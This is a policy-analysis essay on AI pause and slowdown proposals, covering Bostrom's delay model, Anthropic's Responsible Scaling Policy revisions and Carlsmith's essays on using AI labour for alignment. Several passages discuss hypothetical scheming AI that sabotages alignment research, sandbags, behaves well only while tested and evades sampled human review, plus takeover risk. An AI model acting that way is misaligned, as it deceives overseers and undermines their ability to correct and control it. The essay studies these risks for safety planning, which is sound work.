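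Belrose worried even about a global pause that worked. She put the chance that it would lead to tyranny at roughly 30–40%, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1–2%. Anyone who accepts those estimates has reason to reject a global pause, whenever it happens.

Her low estimate came partly from what she called the white box argument. Developers can see and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts all of these connections, and a secret plan to kill people wouldn't help the AI earn good ratings, so she expected training to remove such a plan. A reader objected that training rewards planning and gaining knowledge, which could teach an AI to value power. The tools of the time also couldn't reliably distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that behaved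 well only in training.

Karnofsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few weeks later. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at 10% to 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would immediately pause general improvements in AI capabilities, work on the algorithms behind them and production of the most useful chips. The pause would end when people knew how to advance a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another would begin before the next dangerous step. He thought the whole sequence might take decades.

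He had not held this view a few years earlier. By 2023 he thought that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and this was his main disagreement with Belrose about timing. He also found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and security was too weak to stop someone from stealing one.

But Karnofsky didn't campaign for a pause, because he feared getting a bad partial one. He thought a US law against training runs larger than current ones would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until people could limit the risks. He thought an executive order that the next president was likely to overturn would be bad. He held both views with little confidence.

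He preferred responsible scaling policies, in which companies say in advance under what conditions they would pause. (He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) He expected such policies to attract wider support than an immediate pause, because people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous now can still agree on what would make it dangerous later. Under these policies, as in a late slowdown, developers wait until AI reaches a particular level of capability before they pause. But that level is the point at which AI poses a danger they can't yet contain, and AI might reach it before it can do much alignment research.

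Some of his readers thought he was too pessimistic about public support. One argued that a moral backlash could make AI research shameful and shut the industry down without new laws. But another reader doubted that the public would accept a pause of more than ten years that included chips, since it might effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia and put many people out of work.

### Bostrom's optimal delay

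Finnveden's coalition can delay only until its rivals catch up. In 2026 Bostrom gave a reason why delay might need to be short even if no rivals are catching up. In his model, waiting does harm because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

He assumed that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. At that risk, the remaining 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would have without it.

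The choice changes if people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

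If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), because after that people lose more from another month of ordinary deaths than they gain from a safer launch. A starting risk of 20% gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
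| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1 year 3 months | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9 months | 0.5% |

If AI speeds up alignment research enormously, the model therefore favours a short pause with a much safer result.

Bostrom's fuller model adds the reason to pause late, which is the "safety windfall" he expects once researchers can study AGI itself. About the same number of people die during a month of waiting whenever it happens, so in his model people should wait when the risk is falling fastest. If they can also control how quickly AGI arrives, in some scenarios they should speed up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner. That is a stronger claim than most advocates of a late slowdown make, and it depends on the assumption that research on weaker systems goes more slowly.

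He also considered what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it repeatedly, and the chance that it fails each test equals its actual risk. A system with an 80% risk usually fails, while systems with 10% and 20% risks usually pass and are hard to tell apart. The best plan then depends on the results, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer wait if it keeps failing. But alignment researchers worry that a dangerous system could recognise the tests and behave well until they are over, a possibility his analysis leaves out.

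The advice to keep the pause short depends heavily on counting only people alive now. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom had shown that if all possible future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. When he posted the new paper online, he explained that he had planned to include that perspective but set it aside, and that the best timing overall would depend on factors he hadn't covered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Counting future generations weakens the case for a short pause more than the case for a late one. Someone who would accept a delay of 50 years still has reason to spend much of it at the stage when research is most productive, if people can control the AI systems of that stage.

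Bostrom's pause also starts later than many advocates of a late slowdown would want, when AGI already exists and its developers are deciding whether to scale it up and deploy it fully. By then someone could steal the system, or people could use slightly weaker systems to make biological weapons. He gives the spread of such weapons and a greater chance of war as reasons to keep the pause short.

He thought the least risky pause was one in which the leading developer spends some of its own lead, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he saw little room for such a pause in early 2026, when it was unclear who was ahead and any lead was a few months at most.

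A pause imposed by a government could last longer, but it might exempt military projects or become permanent. Bostrom described how leaders could keep postponing a launch without ever deciding to cancel it, because waiting a little longer would seem sensible each time. Scientists did end their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but it is unclear whether countries will ever lift their bans on human cloning.

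Bostrom suggested that if the United States and China were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Inspectors could verify this fairly easily, but AI systems would lose much of the computing power they need for alignment research. To continue that research during the pause, the two countries would have to keep some of those data centres running and let inspectors confirm that nobody was using them to train a more capable model.

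## 2023 to June 2026: Anthropic's stated views on automating alignment and slowing down

In March 2023, two weeks before the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the possibility of halting AI progress to make time for safety research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that Anthropic didn't know how hard alignment would be, and described a range of possibilities and what the company would do in each.

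| How hard alignment turns out to be | What Anthropic said it would do |
| --- | --- |
| Easy, because existing methods are already largely sufficient | Help bring about useful applications sooner, and perhaps turn to policy problems |
| Hard, but solvable with a large scientific and engineering effort | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Nearly impossible | Possibly join a collective effort on safety research, with AI progress halted in the meantime |
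| Impossible | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that institutions can prevent dangerous AI |

The halt in the nearly impossible case, like a late slowdown, is meant to let safety research catch up. But it would begin when people found evidence that alignment was extremely hard, whatever AI could do by then. Anthropic warned that this evidence might appear suddenly and be hard to spot, because in the worst cases AI might seem easy to align until it was very powerful. Anthropic therefore wanted to act as though it might be in a pessimistic case until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

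Anthropic still saw reasons to build larger models. It argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic used this argument to justify staying close to the most advanced developers, while Bostrom later used a similar one to recommend pausing late. Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

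Anthropic gave AI a large role in supervision and a smaller one in research. It thought people couldn't supply enough accurate feedback to align advanced systems, so AI would have to partly supervise itself or help people supervise it. It also wrote that making models more honest and easier to correct lets them "assist with alignment research". It didn't propose an automated researcher like the one OpenAI announced four months later.

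Anthropic had already held back a model for safety reasons. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but prioritized safety research over a public release, then began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This is a small example of using a lead for safety, although Anthropic described only a delay in release, not a pause in training.

### Bowman's "homework" stage

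Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) gave AI a much larger role. Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. He wrote that "nothing here is a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic" and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. But he drew heavily on internal discussions and published with the company's permission, so the essay is decent evidence of what people there were considering.

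Bowman divided the future into three stages. In the first, developers prepare. The second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when AI can replace people in any remote job, including AI research, but isn't yet dramatically superhuman. In the third stage, AI is broadly superhuman and acts too quickly for people to follow.

Bowman expected developers to learn how to align substantially superhuman AI during the homework stage. He hoped they could rely largely on human-level automated researchers, while people understood the work well enough to judge its progress. By the end of the stage, developers would need to have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment, or a related problem such as corrigibility, meaning that an AI reliably accepts correction. He thought they would be unlikely to recover from a major error after that.

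He didn't call for a slowdown during this stage. He expected AI to speed up both capabilities and safety research, and warned that the stage might end abruptly in an intelligence explosion. He advised preparing for the third stage earlier than might seem necessary.

Bowman discussed pausing as part of the preparation. He wanted Anthropic to be able to stop developing and releasing its most advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, however long that took. Planning ahead could keep the damage to the company's finances and morale from being fatal. Bowman didn't make the connection, but if safeguards fell short during the homework stage, such a pause would be very close to a late slowdown, since automated researchers could work on the missing safeguards.

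He also gave commercial reasons against relying on a long delay. He thought Anthropic might manage with an AI research assistant used only by its own staff under heavy expert monitoring, but that this would leave the company in "a very delicate situation". He wanted methods good enough for a broad release, partly to benefit others and partly to keep the company in business. Leike had been content with an assistant for internal use.

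One commenter doubted that the homework stage, in which AI does the alignment research, would last long enough. The commenter thought that AI able to replace top researchers would probably make AI research more than ten times as productive, so an intelligence explosion might already be under way by then. The commenter wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between AI at the level of top human experts and anything wildly smarter. During the delay, developers would use AI labour to gain more time, for example by improving how countries detect data centres and verify agreements. They would also try to make the expert-level systems trustworthy enough to take over difficult decisions.

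In 2025 Anthropic warned that misaligned models might have a motive to sabotage the alignment research they were given. If so, developers would at best be unable to trust their most useful tools, which would be a great loss, and at worst would trust them and not notice the damage. Anthropic thought it unlikely that researchers would understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they would know if they had.

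### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's promises to stop are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised repeatedly since September 2023. The policy sets AI capability thresholds and the safety measures that should go with them.

| Version | Threshold for automating AI research | What Anthropic planned at the threshold | Promise to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | None | Not applicable | Pause or delay whenever required safety measures fall behind |
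| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Stronger safeguards | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Two levels: replacing an entry-level remote researcher, and two years of progress in one | Security against theft, and a written case that it has reduced the risks of misalignment | As before, with a possible exception if a rival goes ahead unsafely |
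| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | Research on extreme security, close monitoring of AI development, alignment tests and risk reports | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic (2023) wrote the first version of its policy with advice from ARC Evals, which was developing the general framework with Christiano. Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build more capable models "outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. It added in a footnote that the existence of dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The policy's threshold for autonomous AI was about self-replication, and a model would reach it by succeeding at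 half of a set of tasks such as those needed to gather resources and survive without human help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced a threshold for systems that can do AI research, because they might improve AI faster than people could assess the risks. It also changed self-replication from a threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further tests.

By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could make effective training compute grow as much in one year as it had in an average two years between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic estimated its yearly growth by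 multiplying three factors:

4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

Two years of growth in one would therefore be about 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to protect the model from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and explain in writing how it had reduced the most immediate risks from misaligned goals. AI R&D-5 required protection from states, and Anthropic expected to need a written case there too. If Anthropic couldn't provide the stronger security when a model needed it, the company would pause training on anything equally capable. The pause would end when the security was good enough, even if alignment research had made no progress.

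A footnote in the 2025 policy also weakened Anthropic's promise to stop even if its rivals continued. If a rival was about to pass a threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. But it said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

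#### The 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, the policy recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that neither attackers, employees, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it could not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

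Anthropic's reason applies to any developer that slows down alone. It said that if one developer stopped to work on safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

It kept two promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models, which it defined as models past the threshold for automating AI research:

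- **If Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If its rivals are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

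Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead closely resembles Finnveden's cautious coalition, which stops at a dangerous level of capability and uses its lead to work on alignment. Like a late slowdown, the promise also ties a delay to AI's ability to do research. But Anthropic didn't say that AI would do safety research during the delay. The promise is also unlikely to apply in a race as close as the one Bostrom described in early 2026.

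Critics focused on the promise that Anthropic had dropped. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called this the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He thought it was better to break a commitment openly than to break it silently later, and approved of another writer's remark that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines".

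In an online discussion of the change, one participant accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. Another replied that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to do so.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances it thought appropriate. That answers the charge that it had ruled out pausing alone, but freedom to pause is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

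#### What counts as automating AI research

Anthropic has also found it hard to define when these promises apply. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model passes the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold can also be met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

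Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough to meet the threshold, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. The threshold also wouldn't be met if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by the same amount. Anthropic wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and progress at a steady pace might simply continue at that pace.

A doubling in the pace of progress makes sense as a warning of an intelligence explosion, but it would be a poor signal for starting a late slowdown. AI could do a great deal of alignment research while overall progress stayed steady, and Anthropic's promises to delay would not yet apply. If the pace doubled, the company would start its delay when progress was already unusually fast.

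### When AI builds itself

In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 4 June he and Marina Favaro published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which gave internal evidence of the company's progress toward this.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2026 | Reason for caution |
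| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May | Counts quantity, not importance |
| Code each engineer added per day | The 2024 level | Eight times as much in the second quarter | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to Anthropic |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% six months earlier | 76% in May | Another copy of Claude judged success |
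| Speed-up of code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April | Depends on how inefficient the original code was |

In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. Favaro and Clark thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Claude could also write code faster than people could review it, so people were becoming a bottleneck, as Finnveden had feared they would in alignment research.

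They found early signs that Claude was improving at deciding what to try next. They took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models were often useful when a researcher was going wrong, but they were not yet better judges of research than people.

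The most relevant result for alignment came from an April experiment on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can do alignment research when the results can be given a clear numerical score. The poor transfer also suggests that a method can score very well without solving the problem researchers care about.

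#### Three futures and an option to pause

Favaro and Clark described three ways things might go:

1. **Progress stalls.** Today's AI still changes the economy as it spreads. They thought this unlikely, though it would give society the most time to adapt.
2. **AI does most of the work.** People continue to set the direction of AI research and judge the results. They thought this was where the evidence pointed.
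3. **AI builds its own successors.** People mostly check what it does, and its access to computing power determines the pace.

They were least certain how alignment would turn out in the third case. AI might find new solutions, or be wise enough to halt development if it couldn't. Or the occasional misalignment in current models might get worse with each generation until people lost control. Christiano had suggested in 2019 that AI systems might choose to stop, but then the systems whose judgement is in question would be deciding whether to slow down.

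They also wanted people to be able to slow AI development themselves. They thought it would be good to have the option to slow or pause so that society and "alignment research" could "keep up with the advance of the technology". But a slowdown that only let the least careful developers catch up could make everyone less safe. They set several conditions for one that would work:

- Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier would have to take part, in more than one country and on the same terms.
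- Each would have to be able to verify that the others had really stopped.
- An agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

They wrote that if the means of verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which company was ahead. This objection is good when rivals are close behind, but weaker when a company has a long lead. Anthropic's own policy still promises a delay when the company has a long lead.

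### Self-interest and practicality

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Scientific American was closer to the original proposal, reporting Anthropic's view that companies should be ready to slow down.

Nolan also pointed out that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company has a commercial interest in telling investors that its product may soon improve itself, and it would benefit from an agreement that stopped everyone while it was ahead. But a real pause would disappoint investors who had paid for rapid growth, and verification would apply to Anthropic too.

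Clark told Axios that Anthropic had always found it best to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming (Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026)). That explains why Anthropic would publish early, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive. A better reason to be cautious about the figures is that they come from Anthropic's own records, and in some cases from one copy of Claude judging another.

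Favaro and Clark themselves made many of the arguments that a slowdown would be impractical. They wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust. "We don't have that long," they wrote. They promised research on verification and meetings with governments, other companies and outside groups, but they had no working verification system.

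The proposal therefore ties a slowdown to the needs of alignment research, which Bowman had not done, but it isn't yet a plan for a late slowdown. Favaro and Clark didn't specify a capability level at which to stop or propose using AI for alignment research during the pause. They could reasonably have assumed that AI would help, since their evidence included AI doing such research, but their proposal would also fit a pause that began earlier or left the work to people.

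Anthropic's policy comes closer on timing, because it promises a delay once the company has both AI that can automate research and a clear lead. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached the threshold, whether it is ahead and when it has lost its lead. In 2024, Bowman suggested a good test for such policies. He imagined a developer that adopted Anthropic's rules but was run by someone who thought the dangers of advanced AI were mostly nonsense. Good rules would still make that developer behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. Under the 2026 rules, that person could decide that there was no clear evidence of a lead and continue without delay.

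## 2025 and 2026: Joe Carlsmith on AI labour for safety and the time to use it

Carlsmith worked out in three essays how AI labour and a slowdown might support each other. He wrote two in 2025, before leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic that November, and the third in March 2026. He considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety, but thinks people will need extra time even if it succeeds.

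### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith starts from three abilities that people need in order to develop advanced AI safely, and suggests how AI could strengthen each.

| Ability | What it means | How AI labour might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety progress | Developing each new level of AI capability safely | Alignment research, and better computer security against rogue AI |
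| Risk evaluation | Judging and forecasting how dangerous a development would be | Designing tests, making forecasts, and checking safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) |
| Capability restraint | Steering or holding back AI development when safety requires it | Finding deals that rivals can accept, and ways to verify that they comply |

Carlsmith pictures AI capability as a single scale. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built. Its safety range extends up to the most capable AI the developer could use safely. People lose control if the frontier rises too far beyond the safety range.

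In these terms, the capabilities feedback loop raises the frontier. The safety loop strengthens the three abilities, and people can use them to extend the safety range as fast as the frontier rises or to hold the frontier down.

Carlsmith mentions only in a note that restraining AI capabilities also leaves safety researchers without more capable AI, so the safety loop stalls too. A slowdown that relies on AI labour therefore has to start with systems that are already good enough for the work.

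Some people deny that AI can help this early. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 text by Leahy and colleagues, who see an "ordering error" in plans to use AI to solve alignment, because developers need aligned AI before they can do so safely. He replies that people would be extremely foolish to give up on AI help now, without seriously trying to use it. He calls it the most powerful and most dangerous tool available.

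### The sweet spot and the "spicy zone"

AI is in the sweet spot when it can greatly help with safety but can't yet disempower humanity. The upper limit of this range depends on the world as well as on the AI. For example, better computer security, which AI could help provide, would let people work safely with more capable systems.

Carlsmith calls the range beyond the upper limit the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to. The danger there is greater if there are many ways to take over, or if a few AI systems could do it without much coordination.

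| When developers slow down | What AI can add to safety work | What prevents a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the sweet spot | Limited help, so people do most of the work | AI is too weak |
| In the sweet spot | Radical improvements | Countermeasures |
| In the spicy zone | At least as much | The AI's own motives |

A month of delay in the spicy zone may produce a lot of research, but if the AI's motives are bad, people may not survive to use it. Carlsmith therefore suggests that people aim to use whatever limited restraint they can manage in the sweet spot.

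Stopping at the sweet spot would still be frightening, because countermeasures might be the only thing preventing an AI takeover, and the AI could probably drive rapid capabilities progress if anyone set it to that task. To stay at the sweet spot, developers would have to keep the AI away from some of its most profitable work.

Carlsmith adds that people might not be able to tell when they are in the sweet spot. This worry seems realistic, because Anthropic has had difficulty deciding whether its models could automate AI research.

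Different kinds of safety work may also have different sweet spots. If AI becomes good at helping people coordinate before it can do expert alignment research, early systems could help arrange a slowdown that gives later systems time to do that research. The early systems might act as negotiators, design chips that reveal how they are being used, or carry out inspections without exposing commercial secrets. They could also help attack dangerous projects, although Carlsmith thinks military enforcement is one of the scariest uses of AI for safety.

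Yudkowsky's pivotal act was a single action meant to end the period of danger. Carlsmith instead expects many smaller improvements by many people and AI systems, which he calls "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts". In his 2026 essay, he adds that restraint is an especially political problem, so abundant AI labour may help less with it than with technical research.

### Sabotage and escape

Carlsmith considers three core objections to relying on AI for safety work. AI might sabotage the work, AI capable of helping might also be capable of taking over, and people might be unable to tell whether the work is any good.

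An AI system that wanted power might do excellent capabilities research while quietly spoiling alignment research. Carlsmith suggests three ways around this:

1. The first systems capable of expert alignment research may not scheme. If they arrive soon, developers will probably have built them much like the models of 2025, which he thought were very unlikely to be scheming. Alignment research also doesn't need a single AI with long-term goals, because many systems could each do a short task.
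2. If such systems would scheme by default, researchers may learn to detect and prevent it, with help from weaker AI.
3. Developers may be able to get useful research even from schemers, by checking everything and restricting what the systems can do.

He finds the last option very frightening, and says that developers who seem to be heading towards it should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. Reviewers in ordinary science are used to mistakes and some fraud, but not to large numbers of capable colleagues who want the whole field to fail. A schemer might also "sandbag", or deliberately withhold good work, and reviewers can't recover that work by rejecting bad research.

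Carlsmith responds to the danger of takeover by arguing that useful AI should arrive no later than dangerous AI, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve alignment to make its successors share its goals. Any safe period between the arrival of useful AI and the arrival of dangerous AI would have to come from countermeasures.

### Why experiments are easier to check than concepts

The dispute over whether people can judge alignment proposals began with Leike's plan in 2022. Carlsmith added to it by dividing alignment research according to how people can check it. Empirical alignment research produces results that others can test. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Anyone who doubts the explanation can repeat the experiment with different code and see whether the effect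 disappears.

Conceptual research here means research that people can check mainly by thinking and arguing, whether or not it took much imagination. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't qualify because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Carlsmith thinks scientists have a good record of judging work when they can correct mistakes through experiments or use formal methods such as proof. Progress is harder in neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and in economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments. Philosophers and people who try to predict the distant future have even less evidence to work with, and their disagreements last longer.

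By this standard, empirical alignment research is unusually well placed. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change its internal workings and see what happens, often with less computing power than capabilities experiments need. But if standard training methods turned out to produce schemers, researchers might have to train many large models from scratch to find a better method, which would be very expensive.

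Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at judging the work AIs produce, since they need to know whether an AI's business plan or cancer treatment is good. Carlsmith takes only a little comfort from this. A mistake in capabilities research may waste a training run, whereas a mistake in a safety case might be impossible to correct. Companies might also automate AI research long before sciences such as biology, in which case they would learn to judge harder work too late.

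Mathematics may make some of the conceptual work easier to check. Irving told Reed that alignment theory might be unusually easy to automate, because AI can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs. People would still have to judge whether a theorem describes the AI companies build.

### From empirical to conceptual research

Carlsmith's plan is to automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. He suggests several experiments that AI researchers could run in large numbers:

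- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people to notice.
- Train an AI only on information from before a certain date, and score its forecasts of what happened next.
- Build a simulated society and see whether people can use AI to predict what its inhabitants will do.

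Each experiment has a known answer, which researchers can hide from the people or AI systems they are testing. If a method of supervision repeatedly leads non-experts to the right answer, researchers have some reason to trust it when nobody knows the answer.

Researchers can also study how behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose they can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. If they train an AI on level 1 and it does well on level 2, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. This is a sensible test of an honest system, but a scheming AI could do well on level 2 in order to be trusted on level 3.

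An honest system may also fail the step. Irving described Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022, which mostly answered factual questions and had learned to avoid racist remarks. After researchers also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving acknowledged that newer models carry good behaviour into new situations more reliably. But a similar failure in conceptual research would be much harder to spot than Sparrow's, which the team could see by reading the poems.

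The plan seems circular if people need to do a great deal of conceptual research to build an AI that can do conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't, just as they don't need to make many discoveries in physics to build an AI that can do physics. He accepts that the safety case for an AI that does conceptual research would be partly conceptual, because someone has to decide what the experiments imply as a whole.

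### Human review and hand-off

Carlsmith points out that developers can build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without a hand-off, because such AI can still work under human supervision. Before hand-off, AI could work continuously while people checked the results and stepped in only when they found a problem. He thinks this arrangement could in principle continue even if the AI were significantly superhuman at alignment research.

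Human review could turn into hand-off without anyone deciding to make the change. Suppose reviewers read one AI paper in 20, chosen at random, and always recognise sabotage when they see it. If the AI sabotages three papers, there is about an 86% chance that the reviewers read none of them. A slowdown could help by giving people time to read more of the work, or by reducing how much of it they need before the next step.

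Carlsmith also warns that delegation can do harm even when AI behaves as intended. People may come to depend on it and understand their own situation less, which would make them less able to notice later problems.

### Why time still matters

In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith writes that even if AI does most or all of the alignment research, "it still matters how much time they have". Automation speeds up the research but doesn't guarantee that it will be finished before the next dangerous system arrives. He thinks opponents of restraint who admit that humanity might need more time to survive are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those cases.

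How people plan to use a slowdown affects what it should allow. Automated alignment research needs capable AI and a lot of computing power to run it, so a ban on using advanced AI would prevent that research. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Detailed computer copies of human brains could work much faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on making them. He thinks safe AI researchers are more promising.

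Extra time would also let developers use less efficient methods. Irving told Reed that during a temporary pause, developers might be able to use algorithms two to ten times slower than the alternatives. Christiano had thought in 2018 that a project with a tenfold handicap was almost certain to fail, but he was imagining a project whose competitors did not pause.

Irving wants governments to slow development now, because all the evidence so far comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways. This reasoning supports being careful before AI passes human level more than it supports waiting to slow down until AI can do expert alignment research. He is fairly relaxed about the economic cost, because he thinks people could spend years learning to make better use of existing models.

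### Forms and costs of restraint

Carlsmith thinks restraint by one company could easily be too little, whether the company uses up its lead or drops out of the race and publishes safety research. He is more hopeful about national regulation. A regulator could require a company to justify a dangerous step before taking it, to at least the standard used for nuclear power or commercial flight. The regulator wouldn't need to build AI itself, just as aviation authorities approve aircraft without making them.

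Agreements between countries are harder, but Carlsmith doesn't think rivals always have an incentive to race. Suppose a government believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is certain to rush, the government has good reason to rush too. If the rival goes slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. In that case, if extinction is assigned a value of zero, the government gains from rushing only if it values a future that it leads more than 1.8 times as much as one that the two countries shape together.

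Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. A government that assumes its rival will cheat may therefore bring about the race it fears. But the reasoning fails for a leader who doesn't believe superintelligence is dangerous and so sees no reason to wait.

An international agreement would also need a way to let development continue. To approve a new American system, an international body might have to study its developer's most valuable secrets, and some of the inspectors might be Chinese or secretly work for China. Any leak could speed up hidden projects and shorten how long the pause could safely last. Unlike a permanent stop, a late slowdown has this problem because its purpose is to let developers build the next system once they can do so safely.

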